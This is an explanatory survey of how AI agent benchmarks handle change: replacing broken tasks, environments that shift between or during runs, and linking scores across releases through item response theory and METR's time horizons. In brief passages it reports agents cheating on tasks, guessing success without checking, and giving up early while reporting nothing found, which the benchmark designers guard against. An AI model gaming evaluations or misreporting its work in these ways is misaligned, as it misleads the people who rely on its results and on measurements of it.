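Replacing tasks takes considerable work. Gill and colleagues estimate that each task took 9–18 hours of expert work, and Gou and colleagues spent at least 1,000 hours on 130 tasks, or nearly eight hours each. If KNOWS lost 12% of its tasks in a year, as an older set of web tasks did, replacing them would take roughly 120–240 hours. The actual number should be lower, because the tasks in KNOWS depend less on particular websites and some will only need repairs.

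More labour would not necessarily close the gaps in these policies. A watch list can show that a reference page has changed, but not that someone has published a new page that answers the whole question. The task would then become much easier, though the grader would still work. "Similar complexity" is also hard to judge, and neither policy includes a test for it. Running the same agents on the old and new tasks would help, but only if the old task still works, and tasks are often replaced because they no longer do.

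Archiving also has limits. Gill and colleagues want archived versions to keep old results interpretable and reproducible. Keeping them interpretable is realistic, since anyone can look up what the task was and how it was graded. Reproducing them is harder because the archive contains the tasks and graders but not the web as it was at the time, so a new agent run on an old version is still tested on the current web.

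### Writing tasks that current models fail

People can also look for tasks that the best available models fail. Dynabench, a platform from 2021, organised this search for language models on short tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. A contributor might write a sarcastic review that the model wrongly classified as positive. Developers could train the next model on such examples, and contributors would then look for the new model's mistakes.

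It seems natural to expect steady progress from this cycle. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that it can stall after three rounds. Their theory concerns classifiers, which are models that give each case one of a fixed set of labels. Let D be the full range of cases that matter, and D₀ the initial collection of examples. Each round t has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier h_t that makes errors on at most a share ε of the current collection D_t.
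2. Contributors find the cases in D that h_t gets wrong. Call this set E_t.
3. The next collection, D_{t+1}, combines D₀ and all the sets of errors found so far, usually in equal parts.

At the end, the classifiers decide each case by majority vote. The theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists, that data are unlimited, and that contributors find every kind of error as often as it occurs. These assumptions are optimistic, so a negative result under them is more worrying.

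The first three rounds do help. Assume for simplicity that D₀ already matches D, and write P for the share of all cases. The first classifier has P(E₀) ≤ ε. Half of the next collection consists of its errors, so the second classifier can repeat at most a share 2ε of them, or it would exceed its allowed error rate. The share of cases that both get wrong is therefore at most 2ε². The same reasoning for the third classifier, whose collection has three equal parts, limits its overlap with the first to 3ε² and with the second to 6ε². Three classifiers can only lose a vote if at least two of them are wrong, so

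P(majority is wrong) ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If ε is 4%, the vote is wrong in at most 1.76% of cases.

After that, there can still be cases that every classifier gets wrong. For example, with a million equally common cases and the same ε of 4%, each classifier could get 20,000 wrong, of which 400 are the same every time and 19,600 are different for each classifier. Contributors report all the errors faithfully, but the shared cases make up only 2% of each report. The next classifier can learn everything else in the reports, get the same 400 cases wrong, and still have an error rate of about 2%, well below its limit. Voting doesn't correct those 400 cases because all the classifiers get them wrong. This example works for 51 rounds, after which there are no new cases left for another classifier to get wrong. The theorem shows that for any number of rounds and any weighting of the collections,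 there is some situation in which the vote is still wrong in at least ε²/8 of cases, here 200 in a million.

This is a worst case, and real classifiers could do better. Shirali and colleagues tested this by simulating the cycle with small models, 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on pairs of sentences. The error rate levelled off above zero in both. Runs whose early classifiers had errors more like those in the theoretical example tended to end with higher error rates (the correlations were 0.46 and 0.68). This suggests that the effect described in the proof also occurs with real classifiers, at least small ones. A more complicated design, which combines the results of several cycles, can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but its simplest form needs nine rounds of data collection.

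Most of this does not apply directly to agent benchmarks used only for testing. The theorem is about what developers gain by training on the collected failures, and a test-only benchmark should keep its tasks out of training. Developers also do not combine the previous year's agents in a vote. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that such a benchmark stops being useful after three rounds of new tasks. The theorem is more relevant if developers train on published tasks or close imitations of them, as they can with the large set from SWE-rebench.

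Another result from the same paper applies better to agent benchmarks. If some cases have random labels, no classifier can learn them, so they keep being collected as errors and come to dominate the collection. Broken agent tasks have much the same effect, since every agent fails them. As an agent improves, broken tasks make up a growing share of its failures, and therefore of any benchmark built only from those failures. If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken and a strong agent fails 2% of the other 950, the new benchmark has 19 sound tasks and 50 broken ones. People who write tasks to defeat the best agents therefore need to check them more carefully as the agents improve.

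A set of known failures also leaves out the easier tasks that people give agents every day, so an agent that scores 20% on it could still succeed 95% of the time in practice. Such a set is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often an agent will succeed in ordinary use.

### Can agents write the new tasks?

Agents already install the software projects in SWE-bench-Live, and language models wrote the first drafts of the graders for KNOWS and *Mind2Web 2*. People still had to correct these drafts. Gill and colleagues report that their model's drafts always contained mistakes or missed steps, even though the model had the full task and an example grader.

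Deciding what to test appears to be harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluation of how well models do work relevant to AI research. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

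METR's staff judged the designs by their own needs, and someone with a simpler benchmark might have found some of them useful. The result also concerns designing whole evaluations, which is harder than writing another task to an existing pattern. Gill and colleagues, for example, turned a task about a school presentation on the history of video games into one about gene editing. An agent could probably draft many such variations, but someone would still have to check that each one is solvable and fairly graded. A model that misinterprets a task may repeat the mistake when it writes the grader, which would then pass agents that make the same mistake and fail those that do the task correctly.

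## How can a test show whether an agent copes with change?

Benchmark maintainers usually try to stop change from spoiling their tasks, but some researchers cause it on purpose to see how well agents cope. A change can happen between runs, such as a railway redesigning its booking site, or during a run, such as the last seat on a train selling while the agent is still comparing departures. In the first case, the agent can look at the new site before it does anything, while in the second it is relying on information that has just gone out of date.

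### Comparing the same tasks before and after

The simplest test runs the same agent on the same tasks before and after a change. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks before the change and 60 after it, losing 15 and gaining 5:

| | Solved after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 55 | 15 |
| Failed before | 5 | 25 |

The drop is 10 percentage points, but with only 100 tasks some of it could be chance. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the drop would be

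√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 6.7 points.

The drop is only 1.5 times that, which could easily be chance. But these are the same tasks, and 80 of them had the same result both times. For b losses and c gains among n tasks, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 1) / 100 = 4.4 points.

The drop is now 2.3 standard errors, which would be unlikely if the change had no effect. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 237 tasks in each version for the same precision.

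Pairing doesn't remove all the noise. Agents vary from run to run, so some of those 20 results might have flipped without the change, and we can't conclude that the change broke 15 particular tasks. Running the old version twice would show how many results flip anyway. The formula also treats tasks as independent. If 30 of the tasks use one train server, one bad update can spoil all 30, and the true error is larger than 4.4 points.

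### Changes between runs

Liu and colleagues used their survey of real MCP servers to define 11 kinds of edit, which they call mutation operators:

| Level | Operators |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace one; remove one and move its essential functions to another; add one and rewrite the descriptions of related tools |
| Parameter | Add optional inputs; change an input's type, limits or required status; remove redundant inputs; add or remove inputs and update the tool's description |
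| Description | Rewrite the description of a tool, of its inputs, or of both |

The benchmark MCPEvol-Bench has 201 tasks on 123 servers, which offer 1,272 tools. In each round of edits, a language model picks an operator and rewrites the server's code, and another model tests the result. The agents attempt every task on the original servers, then again after three rounds and after five.

GPT-5.4's average mark fell from 7.23 out of 10 on the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds, a decline of 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.22 to 6.18, or 14.4%. Each model lost about one mark, and the percentages are relative to its starting mark, so they don't measure how many more tasks it failed. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly the same level but lost only 0.38 marks, which is less than two standard errors, judging by the published variance between five repeated evaluations. The marks of three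 weaker models rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues also combine the marks from the three stages into a single score, the average minus the standard deviation. This score penalises improvement as much as decline, so a model with marks of 5, 6 and then 7 scores the same as one with 7, 6 and then 5.

Adding a tool lowered the mark most, by 0.96, followed by adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions (0.90) and rewriting a tool's description (0.81). Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing inputs made almost no difference. The order would probably be reversed in ordinary software, since a program crashes if it calls a missing tool but is unaffected by a new one it never calls. But an agent reads the whole list of tools at the start of each run, so every addition gives it another option to consider. The removals may also have had little effect because they kept the essential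 functions.

The estimates for single operators are rough because, when several operators had affected a task, the team divided the change in its score equally among them. This could attribute half of a harmful edit's effect to a harmless one.

Real updates often affect several parts of a service. If a shop starts to offer payment by instalments, it needs new records, new tools and a different checkout. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, which keeps these parts consistent by representing the service as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as a user's ID or an order number, and the links include the tools that lead from one to another. ProEvolve edits the graph and then updates the data structures, tools and tests to match. It first adds a capability, then adds a shortcut (such as a tool that fetches a customer's purchase history in one call),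 and finally removes something. The team used it to generate 200 versions of an online shop, with 3,000 tasks.

GPT-5 completed 56% of the stages of its tasks in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% with the shortcuts and 45% after the removal. Its tool calls also rose from about 8 to 21 per task, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Scores rose with additions and fell with removals, the opposite of the pattern in MCPEvol-Bench. This may be because ProEvolve's removals can take away a capability altogether. Li and colleagues also generate new tasks for each version, so the scores don't compare performance on the same tasks, and the version with shortcuts may have had easier ones.

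*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps the tasks and data fixed and changes only the website. It has six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, mostly imitating designs from different eras of the web, and tests 231 goals on every version. Some old versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has pop-up advertisements. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to the redesigns, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on successful runs from several versions raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%, though some of that gain may come from practice on similar tasks.

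### When the agent remembers the old version

Unlike an agent that starts every run afresh, an agent with a memory may have notes that are out of date. When Li and colleagues gave agents records of their work on earlier versions, most made fewer tool calls, but their success rates stayed the same or fell.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks in chains. In one chain, the agent must publish a web page on port 8080 in every version, but the deployment method, the folder, the permissions and the rules for code branches change from one version to the next. Other chains follow the history of real software projects, or long conversations in which a user's preferences shift.

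GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual terminal tasks but completed only 31.8% of the chains. Completing a chain means solving all four or five of its versions, and the chain rate is lower largely because a single failure fails the whole chain. If GPT-5.5's failures fell at random, it would complete only about 10% of five-version chains (0.628⁵). It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain chains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks (53.8%) but completed more chains (39.3%), so it may be more consistent across versions, although with 89 chains this difference could be chance.

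Xu and colleagues also tested a memory that logs every revision, keeping the old note, the new one, the reason for the change and the evidence. The log raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 1.5 points and chain accuracy by 3.7. GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of the terminal chains with the log, but two of the eight models solved fewer software tasks with it.

A task score can't show whether an agent has corrected its memory. If a delivery directory moves, an agent may find the new one and finish the task, but leave the old path in its notes. It may also rewrite the whole note and lose a delivery policy that still applies. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the notes as well as the tasks. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications and makes 26 unannounced changes.

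Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 models, scored 81 out of 100 when it could keep its notes between tasks and 26 when it couldn't. But after the first task affected by a change, its notes contained only 38% of the necessary updates, and no other model did better. In 487 cases, a model had correctly recorded the relevant facts before they changed. The notes in those cases contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, and they kept about 90% of the facts that were still true. Agents therefore seem better at keeping valid notes than at correcting outdated ones. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a single task may not reveal everything that has changed.

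### Changes during a run

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which time keeps passing while the agent thinks. In many other agent benchmarks, nothing happens during that time. In one of its 1,120 scenarios, the user asks the agent to schedule two calls and deal with any changes. One person then cancels and the other asks for a different time, so the agent has to update the calendar and send the right emails.

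The grader ignores searching and reading, so agents are free to explore. It checks actions that change something against a graph of the required actions, for content, order, timing and completeness. A check of the final state alone would miss an agent that deleted something important and then restored it.

GPT-5 had the best overall result, completing 42% of the scenarios on the first try, but Froger and colleagues report that it failed the time-sensitive ones. When they stopped the simulated clock whenever a model was thinking, models that had missed deadlines could solve the tasks, which showed that they had failed because they were slow. The 42% is out of date, since GPT-5 is from 2025, but stopping the clock would separate speed from ability in newer models too.

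Sometimes an agent should wait. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ten imitation websites where emails arrive, share prices move and songs are released according to a script. Of the 100 tasks, 38 mainly require watching, for example to tell the user when a share reaches a certain price. Another 42 require actions along the way, such as opening messages to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching after ten minutes.

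The 20 tasks in which nothing happens discourage guessing. The team drew the event times evenly between ten seconds and ten minutes, so an agent that always reported success after nine and a half minutes, without looking at the page, would pass about 36 of the 38 watching tasks but fail all 20 tasks with no event.

Completion rates ranged from 46% to 75% across three models and two waiting tools. One tool pauses the agent for a set time. The other compares the page's text every second and calls the model only when something new appears. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, an article by the same team, reports that when the tasks were stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 at a median cost of $0.48 with the text-comparing tool and 56 at $4.65 with the pausing tool. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 with the pausing tool passed only 70% of the tasks in which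 nothing happens, because it sometimes gave up early and reported that it had found nothing. With the other tool, or with another model, the pass rate was at least 95%.

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs like those in the example of 100 tasks. It simulates six real cities, and 149 of its tasks come in a static and a dynamic form. Both forms start with the same request and the same state of the city, but in the dynamic form the city changes before the agent finishes. In the dynamic form of one task, the agent is choosing a restaurant for a group dinner when the restaurant that meets everyone's needs becomes unavailable and another extends its opening hours.

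Nine models solved an average of 19.1% of the static tasks and 5.7% of the dynamic ones, or 4.0% when unrelated events also took place. The paper reports these drops as 70.3% and 79.3% relative to the static score, which are 13.4 and 15.1 percentage points. The agents tended to look things up once and not check again. They made about 72–95% of their queries in the first third of the time available, and they looked up the affected information after a change in only about a fifth of the relevant runs.

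The published standard errors treat the static and dynamic scores as separate measurements. This is good enough for seven of the nine models because their drops are so large. Grok 4.5's result is less clear, because its scores correspond to passing 22 tasks in the static test and 15 in the dynamic one, a drop of 4.7 points. If it failed seven of the original 22 in the dynamic test and passed no new ones, the standard error is 1.7 points and the drop is convincing. If it failed all 22 and passed 15 others, the standard error is 4.1 points and the drop could be chance. Publishing the number of tasks lost and gained would show how convincing the drop is.

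### Are the changed tasks simply harder?

An agent's score can drop because the new version is harder, even for an agent that has never seen the old one. This is a particular concern with MCPEvol-Bench, where agents start each run fresh and a longer list of tools may be harder to use. Liu and colleagues check that the edited tools work, but not that the tasks remain equally difficult. They found that giving GPT-5.4 a memory raised its score on the most heavily edited servers from 6.24 to 6.71. Without the same test on the original servers, it is unclear whether the memory helped with the changes or with the tasks in general.

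Several teams check that the changed tasks can be solved. Xu and colleagues ran a reference solution on every version of their terminal tasks and discarded four of 356 new versions as invalid. Huang and colleagues replayed complete solutions to the ReScopeBench tasks, with the scheduled changes, under the same resource limits as the agents. These checks don't show whether a changed task is harder than the original.

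Zhou and colleagues went further by telling three models about every change that mattered:

| Condition | Average success of three models |
|---|---|
| The city stays the same | 21.9% |
| The city changes and the agent receives every necessary update | 16.3% |
| The agent has to discover the changes | 7.2% |
| Unrelated events happen as well | 5.4% |

For these three models, most of the 16.5-point drop came from having to discover the changes, which accounted for 9.1 points. The unrelated events accounted for 1.8. The other 5.6 points remained even when the agents knew about the changes, and could reflect harder tasks, difficulty in using the updates, or stricter grading, since the criteria for dynamic tasks also cover whether the agent responds to the changes.

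ReScopeBench uses a different control by running the same tasks with the agent's notes erased each time. If a change only made the tasks harder, scores should fall both with and without notes. When changes affected the availability of things such as items or time slots, the advantage of keeping notes shrank by 40 points at the first affected task, so outdated notes probably caused much of the loss. But agents without notes score so low to begin with that they have little room to fall, so a harder task could also shrink the advantage.

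A cleaner experiment would train one group of agents on the old version and another on the new one, then test both groups on both versions. If each group did better on the version it was trained on, a difference in difficulty could not fully explain the results. TimeWarp's six versions make this experiment possible, and agents trained on only one of them are brittle, which suggests that familiarity matters.

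The opposite problem is a change that an agent can ignore and still pass. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns fixed tasks into tasks that change during a run, and tests the graders for this problem. A grader must reject a solution that ignores the change and accept one that accounts for it. With the change switched off, it must agree with the original grader.

### Do simulated changes resemble real ones?

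Liu and colleagues measured how similar their simulated edits were to real updates of server code, using three language models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the simulated edits scored 0.63, 0.52 and 0.53 against real updates. Real updates scored 0.71, 0.46 and 0.45 against each other, and random pairs scored between 0.30 and 0.42. The simulated edits therefore look realistic as code, but they may not affect agents in the same way as real updates. An edit as small as one new phrase in a description can lead an agent to take different steps, as in the Beijing–Shanghai task.

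The team also tried 86 tasks on 50 real past versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the old ones, and the two Claude models also did worse on the old ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problems in their simulation also occur in reality, but the agents did better on the newer real versions and worse on the newer simulated ones. The tasks were presumably written for the current servers, and the old ones may lack something the tasks need. The comparison is good evidence that scores depend on the version, but not that real updates make agents perform worse. MCPEvol-Bench leaves out servers that require an access key, which companies often maintain and update more frequently.

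The software chains in EvoArena are more realistic because they follow the history of 12 projects. But after each step, the benchmark installs the developers' solution, so an agent never has to build on its earlier mistakes. TimeWarp bases its old designs on archived pages, but those designs may be a poor guide to future websites.

Most of the changes during a run are invented. In LiveGeo, a language model proposes the events and people review them. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of their events is artificial and that none of their tasks involve a short-lived opportunity, such as the chance to buy a share during a brief dip in its price.

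None of these checks measures how often such changes happen in practice. Every dynamic task in LiveGeo includes a change that overturns the original answer, but most real dinner plans presumably go ahead unchanged. LiveGeo's average scores are 19.1% on static tasks and 5.7% on dynamic ones. If only 5% of real tasks changed like this, an agent with those scores would succeed 18.4% of the time, less than one point below its static score.

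## Can scores from different releases be compared?

The most reliable way to compare agents scored on different releases is to run them all on the newest release, within a few weeks of each other and under the same conditions. On live websites, this leaves little time for pages to change between runs.

Evaluators often can't re-test older models on a revised benchmark. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that some models were no longer publicly available, the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been so far behind the best models of their time that they would hardly affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview shortly before they became unavailable.

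The time and labor needed to test a model are another limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that testing one model takes at least one to two weeks. Staff choose a scaffold, run each task six times (about 1,000 runs in all), restart runs that broke, and have several people review any run in which the model may have cheated.

Shorter tests can cost less to run. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) simulated a test that picks each SWE-bench Verified task to match the agent's estimated ability. After 25 of the 500 tasks, the predicted score was on average within 3.2 percentage points of the full score. The method needs estimates of task difficulty from earlier runs, and it can't test a model that nobody can run any more.

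### WebVoyager without shared rules

WebVoyager, the older set of tasks on live websites, has not been actively maintained, so each team that used it decided for itself which tasks had become impossible. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks, Skyvern dropped 8 and Convergence dropped 3. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also dropped some, but the paper lists the numbers as unknown.

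The effect on the scores could be large. The last two columns below show what each agent would have scored on all 643 tasks if it had failed, or passed, every task that its makers removed:

| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported score | If it failed them all | If it passed them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.4% | 89.9% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

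Browser Use could rank anywhere from first to last. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 tasks it called impossible to be only difficult, so the agent would probably have failed a good share of them.

The teams also changed tasks they kept. Skyvern's version of one task asks for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars, while the original asks for five stars, which is much harder to find. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them outdated. One team moved them by eight months, and many others didn't explain what they did. The choice of dates affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Grading differed too. Browser Use had people check the runs its automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successful, so corrections could only raise the score.

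Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. It names the website for each task, generates dates relative to the day of the test, and sets rules for retries. OpenAI's web agent Operator scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues present this as a sign of how much evaluation rules matter, but the two numbers come from different tests. The revision also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and about 15% of the original tasks were easy in this sense. Nobody can say how much of the 18-point gap comes from better rules. (Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.)

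Their proposal for future changes is sensible, though. When a task becomes impossible, the maintainers should remove it for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. This needs no new runs and works even for retired models, if every team has published its result on each task. It doesn't help when a new release adds tasks, because the old agents never attempted them.

### Putting tasks and agents on one scale

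Makers of school exams have a similar problem, since students who sit different versions of an exam should get comparable marks. Many of them use item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. For agents, the two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that agent j completes task i as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i))).

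Here θ_j is the agent's ability and b_i is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. The discrimination a_i sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If an agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time when a_i is 1 and 88% of the time when a_i is 2.

Ability scores account for task difficulty, so two agents can be compared even if they attempted different tasks. But the scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts have to choose a zero, for example by setting the average ability of the tested agents to 0. If they do this separately for each release, 0 means the average for that year's agents, and the scores don't show whether agents improved between releases.

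Anchor tasks solve this. They are tasks that the maintainers keep unchanged in both releases, so any shift in their estimated difficulty should come from the scale. Suppose ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one. They look easier because the new agents are better. To express new abilities on the old scale, the analysts add the difference:

correction = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

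An agent with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has 1.3 on the old one. (This assumes that the units have the same size. If the anchors are also more spread out on one scale than on the other, the analysts have to stretch the scale as well as shift it.)

Now suppose that the solutions to three of the ten anchors have leaked into training data, making each look 1.0 easier than it should. The average difficulty on the new scale falls by another 0.3, to −0.1, and the correction becomes 0.6. Every new agent's ability is then overstated by 0.3, including agents that never saw the leaked solutions. If a new agent really has a 50% chance of solving a task, the model would predict 57%. Average progress between the releases would appear twice as large as it was.

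Looking at the anchors one by one would expose this leak, since seven have shifted by 0.3 and three by 1.3. The median shift, 0.3, would be the right correction. If six anchors had leaked, however, the median would be 1.3, which is worse than the average of 0.9. A large shift also doesn't prove a leak, because the new agents may really have become much better at that kind of task. Rewriting the suspicious tasks, or running them without internet access, would help distinguish a leak from real improvement.

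Anchors are unusually exposed to leaks because they stay in use longest. Tasks on live websites also make poor anchors, because a redesign can make them harder, which would understate the new agents' abilities. Some benchmarks, such as OS-Omni, keep no anchors. The only way to link two of their releases is to run some of the same agents on both.

### Many tasks but few agents

In educational testing, thousands of students may answer a few dozen questions, whereas agent benchmarks often have hundreds of tasks and a few dozen agents. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that this reverses the conditions item response theory was made for. According to Bulut's account of their findings, estimates of the task parameters are poor with 30 test takers. They recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether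 the method recovers the parameter values used in the simulation.

A rough calculation shows what this means for anchors. If n agents each attempt a task once, with a 50% chance of success and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 2/√n. With ten agents, that is 0.63. For ten anchors and ten different agents per release, the standard error of the correction is

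√(2 × 0.63² / 10) = 0.28.

The correction of 0.3 in the example would be about as large as its own error. Using 100 anchors would reduce the error to 0.09 if the anchors' errors are independent, but they may not be. For instance, if most of the ten agents use models from the same company, a strength of that company's models could make many anchors look easier at once.

The Rasch model needs less data than a two-parameter model because it gives every task the same discrimination and estimates only each task's difficulty. Bulut fitted both models to public results from SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted better, but the abilities from the two models had a correlation of 0.995, so the choice between them hardly affects the ranking. Bulut also simulated leaderboards from 15 AI models and six scaffolds, and the estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones.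 This suggests that the method can rank tasks by difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the method can link releases, because an equal error in every difficulty would make the link wrong without changing the correlation.

### Linking whole benchmarks

Most companies publish one score per benchmark, without results for each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were a single large task. For model m and benchmark b, the predicted score is

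score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope. They set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

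In this method, the models serve as anchors. If several models have been run on two benchmarks, their scores show which one is harder, even if the benchmarks have no tasks in common. Other models connect those benchmarks to older and newer ones. Ho and colleagues linked 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The same calculation could treat two releases of an agent benchmark as separate benchmarks.

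Without results for each task, nobody can check why a score rose. If a model goes from 60% to 70% on a 100-task benchmark, the total is the same whether the ten extra passes are spread evenly over the tasks or all come from leaked ones. Analysts also can't drop the leaked tasks and recalculate the score, as they could with individual anchors.

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A score near zero shows that a benchmark is hard for a model, but gives little information about how hard. Their scale also reduces each model to one number, although models have different strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a new release added more image tasks, Claude models would appear to have become worse even if they hadn't changed.

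*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) applied a similar method to scores published by developers. Its table covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but only 10.3% of the cells contain a score. Even with these gaps, using all the benchmarks predicted the rankings on held-out benchmarks slightly better than using a selection of ten. But if a benchmark has four similar releases and each counts equally, its kind of task gets four times the weight, which can distort the result. When Lin and Lin listed benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, and by 0.63 when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight.

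### Scaffolds move scores too

With all these methods, a change of scaffold can look like a change of model. If the maintainers adopt a better scaffold for the new release, scores on the anchors rise, and the correction attributes the rise to the models. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources were already produced with different scaffolds.

Bulut estimated how much scaffolds matter by splitting each agent's ability into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the particular combination. These are the shares of the variation in ability:

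| Data | Model | Scaffold | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top row is the least trustworthy because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, and for those models we can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row uses only models that appear in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that appear with at least two models. That leaves so few runs that the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far more overlap between models and scaffolds, so its estimate is the most precise.

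The scaffold's small share of the variation can still matter a lot to someone choosing between two good agents. It looks small because the runs on SWE-bench Verified span almost three years and use models that range from very weak to very strong. Some combinations of model and scaffold also work unusually well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38–39% in two others.

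One remedy is to run every new model in a fixed reference scaffold as well as in its maker's preferred one. Terminal-Bench does something like this with a scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the models' abilities without the Terminus 2 runs, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the abilities measured in that scaffold. A reference scaffold therefore seems to rank models fairly well.

### How METR revised its time horizons

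METR's estimates of how fast agents are improving are among the most widely cited, and they changed noticeably when the tasks did. METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. The calculation fits a curve for each agent j,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β_j log₂(t),

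where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's time-horizon method is a form of item response theory in which the time a task takes people stands in for its difficulty. In principle, this makes new releases easy to link, because METR can time people on a new task and place it on the same scale as the old ones without any anchors. But this only works if tasks that take people equally long are, on average, equally hard for agents in every release.

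The original version, Time Horizon 1.0, came out in March 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, increasing the total from 170 to 228. It removed or edited tasks mostly because they were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

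The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose:

| Model | Horizon in 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

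These changes made progress look faster. They cut the estimated doubling time of the best horizon from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models released since 2024. The cut from 109 to 89 days raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks. If their horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the long-run trend would also have become steeper.

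METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the two versions measure the same thing. Those intervals show how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so chance alone should cause much smaller changes. METR itself thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

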